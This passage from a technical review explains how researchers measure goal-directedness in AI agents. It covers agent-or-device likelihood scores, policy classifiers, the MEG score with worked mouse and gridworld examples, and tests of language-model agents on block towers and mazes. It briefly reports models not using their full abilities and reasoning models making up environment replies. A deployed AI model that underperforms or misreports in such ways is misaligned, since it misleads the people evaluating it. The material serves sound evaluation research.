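The planner gets this score, and so does the memorised sequence, which ignores the square. The observer could avoid such a high score by adding the rule "alternate right and up" to the devices. If that rule gets a tenth of the device weight, the probability of an agent drops to about 53%, again for all five controllers. No choice of prior can separate the controllers without a trial in which they behave differently.

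### A wrong goal or a lost ability

Langosco and colleagues used the score to make their distinction between goal misgeneralization and capability failure precise. By their definition, a policy shows goal misgeneralization if it earns little reward in the test environment and its trajectories there are, on average, more probable under the agent hypothesis than under the device hypothesis. If it earns little reward but its trajectories are, on average, more probable under the device hypothesis, it shows capability failure.

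They tried the definition on four kinds of trajectory in a 20-by-20 grid, with every accessible cell as a possible goal:

- In the familiar condition, the policy takes the shortest path to a goal that is always in the same place.
- In the wrong-goal condition, the goal has moved, but the policy takes the shortest path to the old location.
- In the lost-ability condition, the policy starts from an unfamiliar cell and moves at random for 50 steps, unless it happens to cross the route it knows and follows that to the goal.
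- In the robust condition, the policy takes the shortest path to the goal wherever it is.

| Condition | Device | Agent | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 20.8 | 5.7 | 0.9999 |
| Wrong goal | 30 | 14.1 | 0.9999 |
| Lost ability | 69 | 72 | 0.0674 |
| Robust | 30.5 | 10.5 | 0.9999 |

The score distinguishes the lost ability from the other three conditions, and the reward then distinguishes the wrong goal from the robust policy. Both measures are needed because a policy that walks straight to an empty cell looks as much like an agent as one that walks to the goal.

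This test was easy, however, because Langosco and colleagues scripted the trajectories instead of taking them from trained networks, and their example of lost ability is mostly random movement. Fifty random moves have a negative log likelihood of 69.3 under a uniformly random policy, so the device hypothesis did about as well as chance and the agent hypothesis slightly worse. A trained network in an unfamiliar place may fail in a more orderly way, such as by following a corridor in the wrong direction, and the experiment does not show how the score would classify that.

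Langosco and colleagues did not compute the score for their game-playing agents either. Scoring behaviour under the agent hypothesis requires the best moves for every goal on the list. A computer can work these out for a few hundred cells, but not for every reward that an agent might pursue in a large video game. They acknowledge this, and that a useful prior over goals is generally hard to choose. They add that dividing the world into agents and devices does not suit systems made of several agents.

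### Random policies and random rewards

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, looked for a cheaper score. Instead of listing goals and calculating a likelihood for each, they generate examples of more and less goal-directed policies and train a classifier to tell them apart. They use three ways of generating a policy:

- They choose an action at random for every state.
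- They give every state or transition a random reward and find an optimal or nearly optimal policy for those rewards.
- They give random rewards to only some of the states or transitions, with almost none elsewhere, and again find a policy that is optimal or nearly so. Xu and Rivera expect these sparse rewards to favour policies that look further ahead.

The score of a policy π₀ is the ratio of how likely two of these procedures are to produce it. For random rewards against random policies, it is

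$$G(\pi_0)=\frac{P(\pi_0\mid\text{random rewards})}{P(\pi_0\mid\text{random policy})}=\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where p is the probability that π₀ came from the random-reward procedure, when both procedures are equally likely beforehand. The second equality follows from Bayes' rule. It matters in practice because nobody can list every reward function to calculate the first ratio, but a classifier can estimate p from examples. If the classifier gives a policy a p of 0.9, its score is 9.

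With 10 states and 4 actions, there are 4¹⁰ (about a million) deterministic policies. A score of 9 means that random rewards produce this policy about nine times in a million, instead of once.

Xu and Rivera generated 10,000 decision problems of this size. In each state, at least one action left the agent where it was. They solved half of the problems to get optimal policies and used random policies for the other half. The feature that best distinguished optimal from random policies was whether the policy kept the agent in the same state. The second best was the number of different states the agent could reach directly from the states it visited, and the third was how long it took to enter a repeating loop. Agents with optimal policies stayed put less often and could reach more states directly. Combining the features improved accuracy by only 1 to 4 percentage points, and a small neural network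 did no better than logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier.

These results make sense for random rewards. A random policy stays put in at least a quarter of the states on average, whereas an optimal policy does so only where staying brings more reward than anything it could reach by moving. But an agent that has reached its goal may also stay put, so staying put is not a general sign of indifference to goals. Xu and Rivera also found their method much less effective when they removed the structure from the problems. When each action led to a random state, the optimal policies were spread almost evenly over all possible policies, which left the classifier little to detect. Their classifiers also could not reliably separate sparse rewards from dense ones in the 10-state problems.

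Random policies are also a poor substitute for Orseau and colleagues' devices. Few random policies would follow walls or run in circles, so a classifier that has learned to recognise random behaviour may not classify such orderly behaviour as a device's. Xu and Rivera themselves call the earlier mixture of devices more elegant.

Xu and Rivera then moved to Taxi, a standard 500-state environment in which a taxi has to pick up a passenger and take them to their destination. Their classifiers could distinguish policies trained on sparse rewards from those trained on dense ones, but some checks of what the classifiers had learned gave troubling results. In one, Xu and Rivera edited trained policies so that the taxi moved in about half of the states where it had stayed put. The classifiers rated the edited policies as more goal-directed than the originals. In another, they changed 70 to 80 actions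 so that the taxi got stuck in loops, and the rating hardly changed. The classifiers seem to have measured mainly how often the taxi stayed put. Xu and Rivera describe the Taxi results as inconclusive.

### An early trial on a language model

In the same work, Xu and Rivera tried the idea on Llama-2-7B, a small language model from 2023. They fine-tuned some copies with an error signal from every token, or word fragment, in a set of school mathematics problems. Other copies got an error signal from only one or ten random tokens in each text. They treated the two kinds of training as analogues of dense and sparse rewards.

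A classifier then learned to tell the copies apart using their activations, the numbers a network computes while processing text. It also worked on copies trained on a different set of mathematics problems. It gave the highest ratings to the models trained on one token, lower ratings to those trained on ten, and the lowest to those trained on all tokens.

This showed that the training procedure leaves a detectable trace, but not that the trace is related to pursuing goals. The models were not acting in an environment, and Xu and Rivera had no independent way to tell which was more goal-directed. They also tested only one type of model and acknowledge that the classifier may have picked up side effects of the fine-tuning.

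*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* reports a negative result with a related method. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple classification tasks, and used a second classifier to try to identify the task from a network's weights. It did no better than chance. They infer that networks do not store goals in any uniform way. Their classifier received raw weights, while Xu and Rivera's received activations, so the failure doesn't directly contradict the Llama result.

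### Which goals and which devices

The agent-or-device score always depends on the lists of goals and rules. If the list of goals has no limits, almost anything can count as an agent. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) prove that every deterministic policy is the only optimal policy for some combination of goal and environment. For any such policy, there is an environment where departing from it even once permanently removes all chance of success. A triangle that runs in circles would be a perfect agent if it believed it was in such an environment. McGregor and colleagues say the 2018 calculation is one that has to overcome this problem.

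Orseau and colleagues address this by giving complicated goals and rules less weight. In principle, each could get a weight of 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is the length in bits of its description in a chosen programming language. The goal "act exactly as this triangle does" would then get too little weight to matter. But a program that contains a planner and a goal is also a rule from inputs to outputs, so it counts as a device. For any agent, there is therefore a device that behaves the same way, and its description is longer than the agent's goal only by the fixed number of bits needed to describe a planner. Under this prior, the evidence for an agent can never exceed that number of bits, however long the system behaves like one.

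Penalising devices for computing time weakens this imitation. It also biases the scoring towards agents, because the agent hypothesis incurs no penalty for planning, and almost everything may start to look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating with a heavier penalty on goals, such as counting the length of each goal's description twice. This is only an example, and a different penalty could change the verdict in a close case.

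The gridworld calculation also assumes that the triangle knows the map. If an observer is unsure what a system believes, a detour might mean that the system has a different goal or that it is mistaken about the route. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, notes that identifying both an agent's goal and its model of the world from behaviour requires further assumptions, because many pairs of goal and model fit the behaviour equally well. This is a practical problem for language models, since researchers are often uncertain about both the goals and the beliefs of the models they study (*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, 2025).

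An intervention can settle some cases that a score leaves open. The thermostat is a borderline case when connected to a heater. Levine describes connecting it to an air conditioner instead. When the room gets colder, the thermostat then increases the cooling, which makes the room even colder. The rule still predicts its behaviour, but the goal of a steady temperature no longer does.

Even a good description of an agent's past behaviour leaves some uncertainty about how it will behave in new conditions. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) derive bounds on how precisely an observer can predict an agent's behaviour in an unfamiliar environment from behavioural data alone. The bounds apply even if the observer correctly assumes that the agent acts on a model of the world.

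### AlphaGo without its search

An example from Orseau and colleagues shows that a system can get a high agent score without internal search. AlphaGo, a program that plays Go, contains a policy network that proposes moves and a tree search that examines their consequences. The network can play at a high level without the tree search. Describing the network as a device would require listing an enormous number of apparently arbitrary weights, while "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts its moves well. Observers therefore have strong reason to take the intentional stance toward the network, even though on its own it is an amortized policy like controller D.

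Xu and Rivera ran a small test in the other direction on Taxi. They added Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible continuations before choosing an action, to trained policies and expected the results to look more goal-directed. The classifiers rated the new policies about as goal-directed as the originals, with less confidence, and in some runs rated them lower. Given the classifiers' other problems, this is weak evidence about search, but it gives no reason to think the score detects search.

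A low score does not rule out search either. If a planner's goal is to patrol a fixed circuit and the observer's list of possible goals contains only balloons, the calculation will classify the planner as a device, even if it compares hundreds of routes before every step. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) proposes checking whether a system's internal states change as a rational agent's beliefs should, given some goal and a partially observable environment. This requires a model of how the system works inside, which a record of its moves does not provide.

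## Maximum entropy goal-directedness

An agent-or-device score depends on which rules the observer counts as devices. MacDermott and colleagues proposed maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), a score that doesn't require a list of devices. MEG measures how much better a goal predicts an agent's actions than random choice does. The goal is a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. An agent's utility over a trajectory is the sum of these numbers.

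### What a goal predicts

An observer first has to decide what behaviour a goal predicts. The prediction has to allow for mistakes, because a clumsy agent can still pursue a goal, and a single mistake would refute the prediction that it always takes the best action. Orseau and colleagues allow for mistakes by treating all wrong moves as equally likely. For each level of average utility, MacDermott and colleagues instead predict the most random policy that achieves it.

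Suppose a piece of cheese is equally often to the left and to the right of a mouse, and the mouse gets it in 80% of trials. The mouse might go the wrong way 20% of the time whichever side the cheese is on, or it might never go wrong when the cheese is on the left and go wrong 40% of the time when it is on the right. Knowing that the mouse wants cheese gives us no reason to expect the second pattern. The most random policy with an 80% success rate has the first pattern, so using it adds no assumptions about the mouse beyond how often it succeeds.

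This applies the principle of maximum entropy. Entropy measures how unpredictable a distribution is. An action that is certain has an entropy of 0, and a choice between two equally likely actions has an entropy of ln 2, or 0.69 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, mention a justification from game theory. Suppose a forecaster is penalized more when the forecast gives less probability to what actually happens. If an adversary can pick any true probabilities that fit the known facts, the forecast with the highest entropy minimizes the expected penalty.

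For a sequence of decisions, the relevant quantity is causal entropy, which adds up the unpredictability of each action given the state in which the agent chooses it:

$$H(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \ln \pi(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]$$

Causal entropy measures the randomness of the agent's choices and leaves out the randomness of the environment. Suppose one door leads to a single room, another leads to one of four rooms at random, and the agent has no preference among the rooms. Causal entropy is highest when the agent picks each door half the time, but the entropy of the whole trajectory is highest when it picks the second door 80% of the time, because the room that door leads to is also random. Gleave and Toyer warn that maximising trajectory entropy favours actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes.

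### Scoring the mouse

MEG compares the log probability that the best of these predictions gives to the agent's actions with the log probability under random choice. For a policy π with A available actions at each step, the score is

$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\hat\pi\in\Pi_U}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\Big(\ln\hat\pi(a_t\mid s_t)-\ln\tfrac{1}{A}\Big)\Big]$$

Π_U contains the most random policy at each achievable level of average utility. The expectation is over the agent's actual behavior, and the maximum picks the utility level whose policy best predicts that behavior. Subtracting the second logarithm gives the null baseline, a random policy, a score of zero.

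In MacDermott and colleagues' main example, the mouse sees which side the cheese is on and makes one move, left or right. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1. With a single decision, the most random policies give each action a probability proportional to exp(β × its utility), so the mouse should go to the cheese with probability

$$\frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta}+e^{-\beta}}$$

The rationality parameter β represents competence. At β = 0 the prediction is a coin toss, and as β grows it approaches certain success.

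A mouse that goes to the cheese with probability 0.8 has an expected utility of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. (MacDermott and colleagues label the matching policy 0.8, which is its probability of success and not its utility.) The best prediction has β = ln 2, which also gives a probability of 0.8. The score is

$$0.8\ln 0.8+0.2\ln 0.2-\ln\tfrac12 \approx -0.50+0.69 = 0.19$$

The same calculation for other mice shows how the score grows:

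| Probability of going to the cheese | Expected utility | MEG (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0.69 |
| 0.2 | −0.6 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.19 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.69 |

The score is close to zero when the mouse goes to the cheese only slightly more often than chance, but it rises by nearly half of its maximum between 90% and 100%. This makes sense if the score measures evidence against random movement, as MacDermott and colleagues interpret it. If a mouse goes to the cheese in 8 of 10 trials, that record is about 7 times as probable under a predicted success rate of 80% as under random movement. If it succeeds in all 10, the record is 1,024 times as probable under a prediction of certain success as under random movement.

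The score also depends on the conditions in which the mouse acts. If the cheese is always on the left, a mouse that always goes left gets it every time and scores 0.69, the maximum. If the experimenter then places the cheese at random, the mouse gets it half the time and scores 0. The experimenter could not have predicted this drop from MEG in the first setting alone.

### From one decision to many

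When an agent makes several decisions in a row, the value of an action depends on what the agent does afterwards. The prediction therefore has to work backwards from the last step. In a Markov decision process with n steps, the soft value of an action is

$$Q_t(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[r(s')+\frac1\beta\ln\sum_{a'}e^{\beta Q_{t+1}(s',a')}\Big],\qquad Q_n(s,a)=\mathbb{E}[r(s')]$$

Here r(s′) is the utility of the next state s′. The predicted policy chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ_t(s, a)). The logarithm of the sum is a soft version of the maximum. For large β it is close to the value of the best next action, and for smaller β it also depends on how many good options remain.

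For example, suppose a mouse in a corridor makes two moves, each left or right, and the cheese lies two cells to the right and is worth 1. Let β = 2. In the cell next to the cheese, moving right is worth 1 and moving left is worth 0, so the predicted chance of going right is 88%. The soft value of that cell is ½ ln(e² + 1), or about 1.06. The cell to the left of the start has a soft value of ½ ln 2, or about 0.35, even though the mouse can no longer reach the cheese from there. The predicted chance of going right on the first move is therefore 81%, and the chance of reaching the cheese is 0.81 × 0.88, or about 71%.

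To find the β that best predicts a given agent, MacDermott and colleagues use gradient ascent, which repeatedly adjusts a number in the direction that improves the result. The gradient turns out to be the difference between observed and predicted utility:

$$\frac{d}{d\beta}\,(\text{predictive accuracy})=\mathbb{E}_\pi[U]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[U]$$

The algorithm starts with some β, computes the soft values and the resulting policy π_β, and compares the policy's predicted utility with the agent's observed utility. It raises β if the agent does better than predicted and lowers β if the agent does worse, repeating until the utilities match. For the 80% mouse, starting at β = 0 with a step size of 1, the predicted utility is 0 and the observed utility is 0.6, so β becomes 0.6. The prediction is now 0.54, so β rises to 0.66, then to 0.68, and settles at ln 2 ≈ 0.69. There is only one peak, so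 the starting point does not matter. For a mouse that never misses, β grows without limit, but the score converges to 0.69.

The gradient also reveals what the score depends on. Putting the soft values into the definition of MEG and adding up the steps cancels the intermediate values on average and leaves

$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_\beta\big[\beta\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[U]-c(\beta)\big]$$

where c(β) depends on the goal and the environment but not on the agent. So for a known goal in a Markov decision process, an agent's average utility completely determines its score. Among agents that do better than chance on a given task, MEG gives the same ranking as average utility does. It differs in the scale. On the score from the report's first section, which places an agent between random and best play, the 80% mouse gets 0.6. It gets only 28% of the maximum MEG.

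Like the agent-or-device score, MEG cannot distinguish mechanisms that produce the same actions. A mouse that uses a table with two entries, "cheese left, go left" and "cheese right, go right", scores 0.69, and so does a mouse that imagines both moves and picks the one that ends at the cheese. MEG can also give the same score to mice that act differently. The mouse that errs only on the right scores 0.19, as does the mouse that errs equally on both sides.

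A tester who has only recordings of the agent can replace the expectation with an average over them. MacDermott and colleagues call this estimate unbiased, which is true only if the prediction is fixed in advance. If the tester fits β to the same recordings, the score tends to be too high. A mouse that moves at random usually won't go to the cheese in exactly 5 of 10 trials, and over many sets of 10 trials its average score is about 0.05 instead of 0. The error shrinks with more recordings, but a tester who has few should compare the agent with a random policy recorded equally often.

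### Proven properties

MacDermott and colleagues prove that multiplying the utility function by any nonzero number, or adding a constant to it, does not change MEG. Utilities have no natural unit, so a score that depended on the unit would be arbitrary.

Inverse reinforcement learning, an older method, infers which reward an agent is pursuing from its behaviour. Brian Ziebart's maximum causal entropy version in effect fixes β at 1 and fits the weights of a reward function. If researchers put a known utility into the same formula, the predictions depend on the utility's unit. For a mouse that always gets the cheese, doubling the utilities from +1 and −1 to +2 and −2 improves the average log probability from −0.13 to −0.018. For the mouse that gets it 80% of the time, doubling worsens the figure from −0.53 to −0.82, which is below the −0.69 of random choice. MEG avoids this problem by fitting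 β, so if the utilities double, the best β halves and the predictions stay the same.

The second result is that the score is at least 0 and at most ln A per decision, or n ln A for n decisions. A random policy scores 0, and an agent scores the maximum if it follows the only optimal policy. Suppose the goal in the five-by-five maze is to reach the green square within eight moves, and the walls leave only one route that short. All five controllers then score 8 ln 4, or about 11.1 nats.

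Removing the walls lowers the controllers' score to 6.8, even though their moves stay the same. The score drops by ln 70 because there are now 70 shortest routes and the goal does not predict which one an agent will take. Raw scores are therefore hard to compare across tasks, since the highest possible score is higher for tasks that are longer or have more actions and lower for tasks with many solutions.

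The third result is that an agent scores 0 for any utility it cannot affect. A mouse may move perfectly regularly, but it cannot be goal-directed towards tomorrow's weather, because every policy leads to the same expected weather and the most random policy is the uniform one.

### When nobody knows the goal

A tester may suspect that a system has a goal without knowing what the goal is. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a content recommender that might be trying to change its users' preferences in some unknown way. In such cases, they define the system's MEG as the highest it achieves for any utility function in a given class.

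The class can be a neural network that takes in a state and outputs a utility. The algorithm adjusts the network's weights as well as β, again by comparing the agent's behaviour with the current prediction. Unlike the search for β alone, this search can get stuck at a suboptimal solution, so the result is a lower bound on the true score.

A tester can also name target variables, the features of the world that the system might care about, and allow every utility function over them instead of choosing a class of functions. If the target is whether the mouse gets the cheese, the mouse can only prefer getting it, prefer missing it, or be indifferent. The first two preferences give the same score because the utility function for one is the other multiplied by a negative number.

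The targets may include things the agent cannot influence. Suppose a mouse is told "left" or "right" at random and always obeys. If the only target is where the mouse ends up, it scores 0, because it goes to each side half the time. If the targets also include the instruction, it scores 0.69, because a utility function can now reward the mouse for going to the instructed side.

MacDermott and colleagues also prove a theorem about what they call pseudo-terminal goals. Suppose some intermediate variables S carry all the information that connects an agent's decisions D with a later target T. Then

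$$\text{MEG}_T(D)\le \text{MEG}_S(D)$$

The proof turns any utility over T into a utility over S by giving each value of S the average utility of the outcomes that follow from it. Once S is known, this average does not depend on the agent's policy, so both utilities rank all policies the same way and make the same predictions. The best utility over S therefore predicts at least as well as the best utility over T, and may predict better.

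An agent that steers towards an outcome next week must therefore look at least as goal-directed towards the state of the world tomorrow, so testers can find evidence of goal-directedness before the distant outcome occurs. But S has to include everything relevant. If a mouse always gets the cheese, its final position alone does not meet this condition, because the cheese may be on either side. The mouse scores 0.69 for getting the cheese and 0 for its position. If S contains both the mouse's position and the cheese's side, the theorem applies and the score for S is 0.69.

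### Two tests beside a cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tried the algorithms in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right corner, with a cliff along the top row between them. On 30% of moves, wind pushes the agent one extra cell up. The reward is +10 for the goal, −10 for each cliff cell and −1 for every other cell. The researchers calculated one score for this reward and another for an unknown utility, using a small neural network over states.

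In the first experiment, the agent acted at random with probability ε and otherwise took the best action. The table gives some of the results in nats.

| Share of random actions (ε) | Known goal | Unknown goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.09 |

Both scores fall towards zero as the agent becomes more random, as they should. The known-goal score rises slightly at the end, but the values there are too small to matter.

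The size of the known-goal scores is more surprising. An agent that always takes the best action scores 37.8 in the same environment, so taking 10% of actions at random removed about 94% of the score. Since a known-goal score depends only on average utility, the random moves must have lowered average utility sharply, probably by sending the agent over the cliff. The unknown-goal score fell much less, perhaps because the neural network could find a utility function that penalized the cliff less. An agent can therefore score low for a goal it pursues on nine moves out of ten if the tenth move loses enough utility.

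In the second experiment, the agent always acted optimally, but the researchers made the goal easier by extending it from one cell to as many as four, along the top row and down the last column.

| Cells in the goal | Known goal | Unknown goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The known-goal score fell by about half overall, though it rose a little between three and four cells. When more policies can do well, doing well is weaker evidence of steering, just as in the maze without walls. The unknown-goal score stayed high because the optimal agent kept heading for the nearest goal cells. A utility function that rewards only those cells predicts its route better than the true reward does.

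The unknown-goal score can be high because the search has found a goal narrower than the one the agent trained on. Both goals fit the agent's behaviour in this grid, but they would lead to different predictions if the nearest cells were worthless. Making those cells worthless could therefore show which goal, if either, the agent follows.

The search also failed to find the best explanation for a single goal cell, even in a grid of 40 cells. A network that can represent the true reward should score at least 37.8, but the average over several runs was 34.3, with a reported spread of 2.6.

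### Where the score misleads

The result can depend on which variables the tester chooses as targets. If the targets include the agent's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because some utility function rewards exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that scoring a language model with respect to the text it outputs would not be very informative. Using states as targets avoids this problem, but the tester may then miss the variable that matters.

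The score also depends on how finely the variables divide the world. For example, a mouse stands between a piece of cheddar and a piece of brie that swap sides at random, and it always takes the cheddar. The mouse scores 0 if the target records only whether it ate cheese, since either move leads to cheese, but 0.69 if the target records which cheese it ate. A low score therefore means only that the chosen variables provide little evidence of a goal.

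Measuring MEG also requires enough access to the environment to run different policies and see what utility they achieve. A tester does not need a full causal model, but recordings of the agent alone are not enough. This is easy in a simulated grid, but much harder for a recommender whose environment consists of its users. The calculation also takes a lot of computation, because each change to β or to the utility function requires new soft values. MacDermott and colleagues ran their experiments on a laptop and warn that the method may be intractable in larger settings. Approximating the soft values would help, but the unknown-goal score would then be only an approximate lower bound.

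The expectation is over what the agent actually does, so states it never visits do not count. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores. Suppose a mouse first chooses between two halls, each with 50 forks and a crumb of cheese on one branch of every fork. In the left hall it always takes the branch with the cheese, and in the right hall it chooses at random. It scores about 35 nats (50 ln 2) if it starts by going left, but 0 if it starts by going right, even if the rest of its policy is the same.

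For the same reason, a high score does not guarantee that the agent will pursue the goal under distribution shift. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that future work could calculate MEG under interventions to separate true goals from those that merely fit one set of conditions. They note that Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent already takes such changes into account. Randomising the side of the cheese is a simple version of this test. It exposes the mouse that always goes left, but would not distinguish the two-entry table from the mouse that compares moves, since both adapt.

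MEG also gives the maximum score to an agent that minimises a utility. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69, because its behaviour is no more likely to be accidental than that of a mouse that always gets the cheese. This is useful for some purposes, since a system that reliably makes things worse is also steering outcomes. But someone who reads only the score could mistake an agent that minimises the utility for one that maximises it. MacDermott and colleagues mention a simple remedy of making the score negative whenever the agent does worse than random, which would give the fleeing mouse −0.69.

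A score of 0 is also ambiguous. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* gives the example of a mouse in a grid without cheese, where wandering looks the same as searching.

### Uses and relatives since 2024

Later work has mostly cited MEG or developed related measures instead of calculating it for larger systems. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a theoretical argument about human override of AI systems, cites such measures to support its premise that goal-directedness is quantifiable relative to candidate goals. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) apply the same predictive approach to groups in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*. They describe a group as a collective agent if treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed successfully predicts what it does. One of their examples is an actor-critic learning system. The actor is trained to get high scores from the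 critic, and the critic is trained to predict reward accurately, so neither maximises reward, but together they behave like one agent that does. A test of only one part could therefore miss the goal of the whole system.

*Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models* (2025) defines an incoherence score that, like MEG, uses soft values. MEG compares a policy with the best prediction from a goal, whereas the incoherence score measures how far a policy diverges from a new policy derived from its own soft values, which favours the actions with higher values. A score of zero means that the original policy already chooses actions in line with its own expected future rewards.

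Tom Everitt, one of MEG's inventors, later worked with colleagues to develop a capability-adjusted score and apply it to language models. MEG does not adjust for capability. If two mice get the cheese equally often, MEG gives them the same score, even if one wants the cheese but has a poor sense of smell and the other has a good sense of smell but little interest.

MacDermott and colleagues had planned to take MEG inside neural networks by using utility functions that read a network's activations, or hidden states. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, did something close to this, although they did not calculate MEG. They gave the language model gpt-oss-20b a grid with a key, a locked door and a goal, and recorded 3,194 decisions. For each state of the grid, they averaged the model's hidden activity over the occasions when it was in that state.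 They then fitted a value function g that is linear in these averages, so that the predicted probability of action a in state s is

$$\frac{e^{\beta g(T(s,a))}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\beta g(T(s,a'))}}$$

where T(s, a) is the state that the action leads to. This is the formula from the single-decision mouse, with β fixed at 1. It looks only one step ahead, so g has to include the value of everything that comes later, whereas MEG would calculate that from the utility of individual states.

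The fitted values predicted 29.2% of the model's actions in new cases when they used activity from before its written reasoning, little better than the 25% expected from guessing among four moves. This rose to 45.2% with activity from the end of the reasoning. Okcu and colleagues also fitted the same kind of value function to the moves of an optimal planner and recovered the structure of those moves much better. The hidden activity therefore contained information about how to solve the task that the model's choices did not consistently reflect.

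A full version of MEG on hidden states would face an extra difficulty. If the hidden states given to the utility function already encode the model's next action, some utility function can reward exactly that action. Any deterministic policy would then get the maximum score, as it does when a tester includes the agent's own actions among the targets.

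## Tests on language-model agents

A language-model agent usually gets its goal from a prompt, so a perturbation test may not show which goal training produced. Langosco and colleagues could identify that goal in their CoinRun agent by moving the coin, but a language model told to "collect the coin" may walk to a coin in an unusual place simply because it is following the instruction. Experimenters therefore mostly test how fully and steadily a model pursues the instructed goal when the task gets long, something goes wrong or another goal competes.

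Experimenters also have to decide whether to tell the model about the change. If they state in the prompt that a corridor has closed or a reward has dropped, the model can use this information without retraining. If they leave it out, the model has to notice the change first, so a failure may mean only that it didn't notice.

A language model can solve a classic puzzle from memory if its training data contained the puzzle and its solution. Training also usually gives models other goals, such as being helpful, avoiding harm and keeping answers short. A model that neglects the prompt's goal may be pursuing one of these instead.

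### Full effort on small towers

Everitt and colleagues' capability-adjusted score compares a model's result with the best result its own abilities allow. In the two-block tower task, that best result depends on how well the model measures the blocks. Each block is between 5 and 10 cm tall, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. The model may take any number of measurements. A single reading of a 9 cm block is typically off by almost a centimetre, but the average of nine readings is off by only about 0.3 cm.

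To calculate that result, Everitt and colleagues record the model's errors when it only has to estimate a height, then run 10,000 simulations. Each simulation takes the true block heights from an actual run, adds a recorded error to each height, and builds a tower from the two blocks that then look tallest. The score's upper reference is the average true height of these towers.

With five blocks, a random pair makes a tower of 15 cm on average, and the tallest pair one of 17.5 cm. Suppose the simulated towers average 17.3 cm and the model's actual towers 16.6 cm. The score is

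$$\frac{16.6-15}{17.3-15}\approx 0.70$$

With three blocks, the tallest pair averages only 16.25 cm. Random and perfect performance then differ by 1.25 cm, so small differences in height have a large effect on the score.

Another task measures how hard the model thinks. The model has to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. This problem is computationally hard in general, but five blocks can be divided in only 15 ways. Everitt and colleagues separately measure how many divisions the model can list, how accurately it works out the towers' heights and how well it picks the best division. In a longer version, the model also has to build the towers move by move. In the most demanding version, it isn't given the blocks' heights, so it has to measure them as well.

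In the building task, the environment has a 20% chance of replacing each action with a random one and a 20% chance of adding an irrelevant Wikipedia passage to its status report. Building two towers from five loose blocks takes at least six actions, so about three quarters of runs should contain at least one replaced action (1 − 0.8⁶ ≈ 0.74).

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in March and April 2025. Most did not use their abilities fully. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their small shortfall could have been due to chance. The most common weakness was careless measurement of block heights. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and then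 built a suboptimal tower anyway.

No model did the full building task perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored very high because they built about as well as they did when asked only to build. GPT-4 and GPT-4o scored lower because they built almost perfectly in isolation but did no better than the others on the full task. MEG does not adjust for ability, so it would not have shown this difference. These models' scores reflect everything the task requires, though, so they do not isolate how well a model recovers from a random action.

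A separate task tests persistence more directly by asking the model to stack 15 blocks. The tower collapses when it reaches a preset height, and the model can then give up or start again. Outside the Gemini family, models that rebuilt higher also had higher goal-directedness scores. A model could pass this test by following the rule "stack any loose block", so rebuilding does not show that it weighed its options. Repetition can also be a malfunction. Everitt and colleagues found that weaker models sometimes got stuck measuring the same block repeatedly, which a tester who only counts measurements could mistake for diligence.

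Longer conversations don't fully explain why the models did worse on larger tasks. When Everitt and colleagues took the Gemini models through all the subtasks one by one in a single conversation, the models generally did better than on the combined task. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers only a little, and they remained well below what its abilities allowed.

A trained preference for short answers would also make a model measure too little, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge. Their score covers only the goal in the prompt, so a low score does not mean that a model has no goals. The results also describe older models. They left out reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering, because these often made up the environment's replies.

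### Turning the grid around

Arghal and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model. Its weights are publicly available, so the researchers could also examine its internal activity. At each step, the model receives the current grid as text, reasons briefly and names a move. The researchers generated 300 grids, from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 cells and from open floors to dense mazes, and ran the model ten times on each. About 97% of its moves were optimal on the smallest grids, 79% on the largest and 67% in the densest mazes.

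Reflecting, rotating or transposing the grids, or swapping the start and the goal, made no statistically significant difference. The smallest p-value for success rate and accuracy was 0.18, meaning that if these changes had no effect, each difference at least as large as the one observed would arise by chance at least 18% of the time.

This is good evidence against a memorised route, but weaker evidence against a directional habit. If the agent is slightly better at moving right than left, reflection makes the task harder when the goal was on the right and easier when it was on the left. These effects largely cancel in the average if the original grids have goals on both sides. Comparing performance by goal direction would reveal such a habit.

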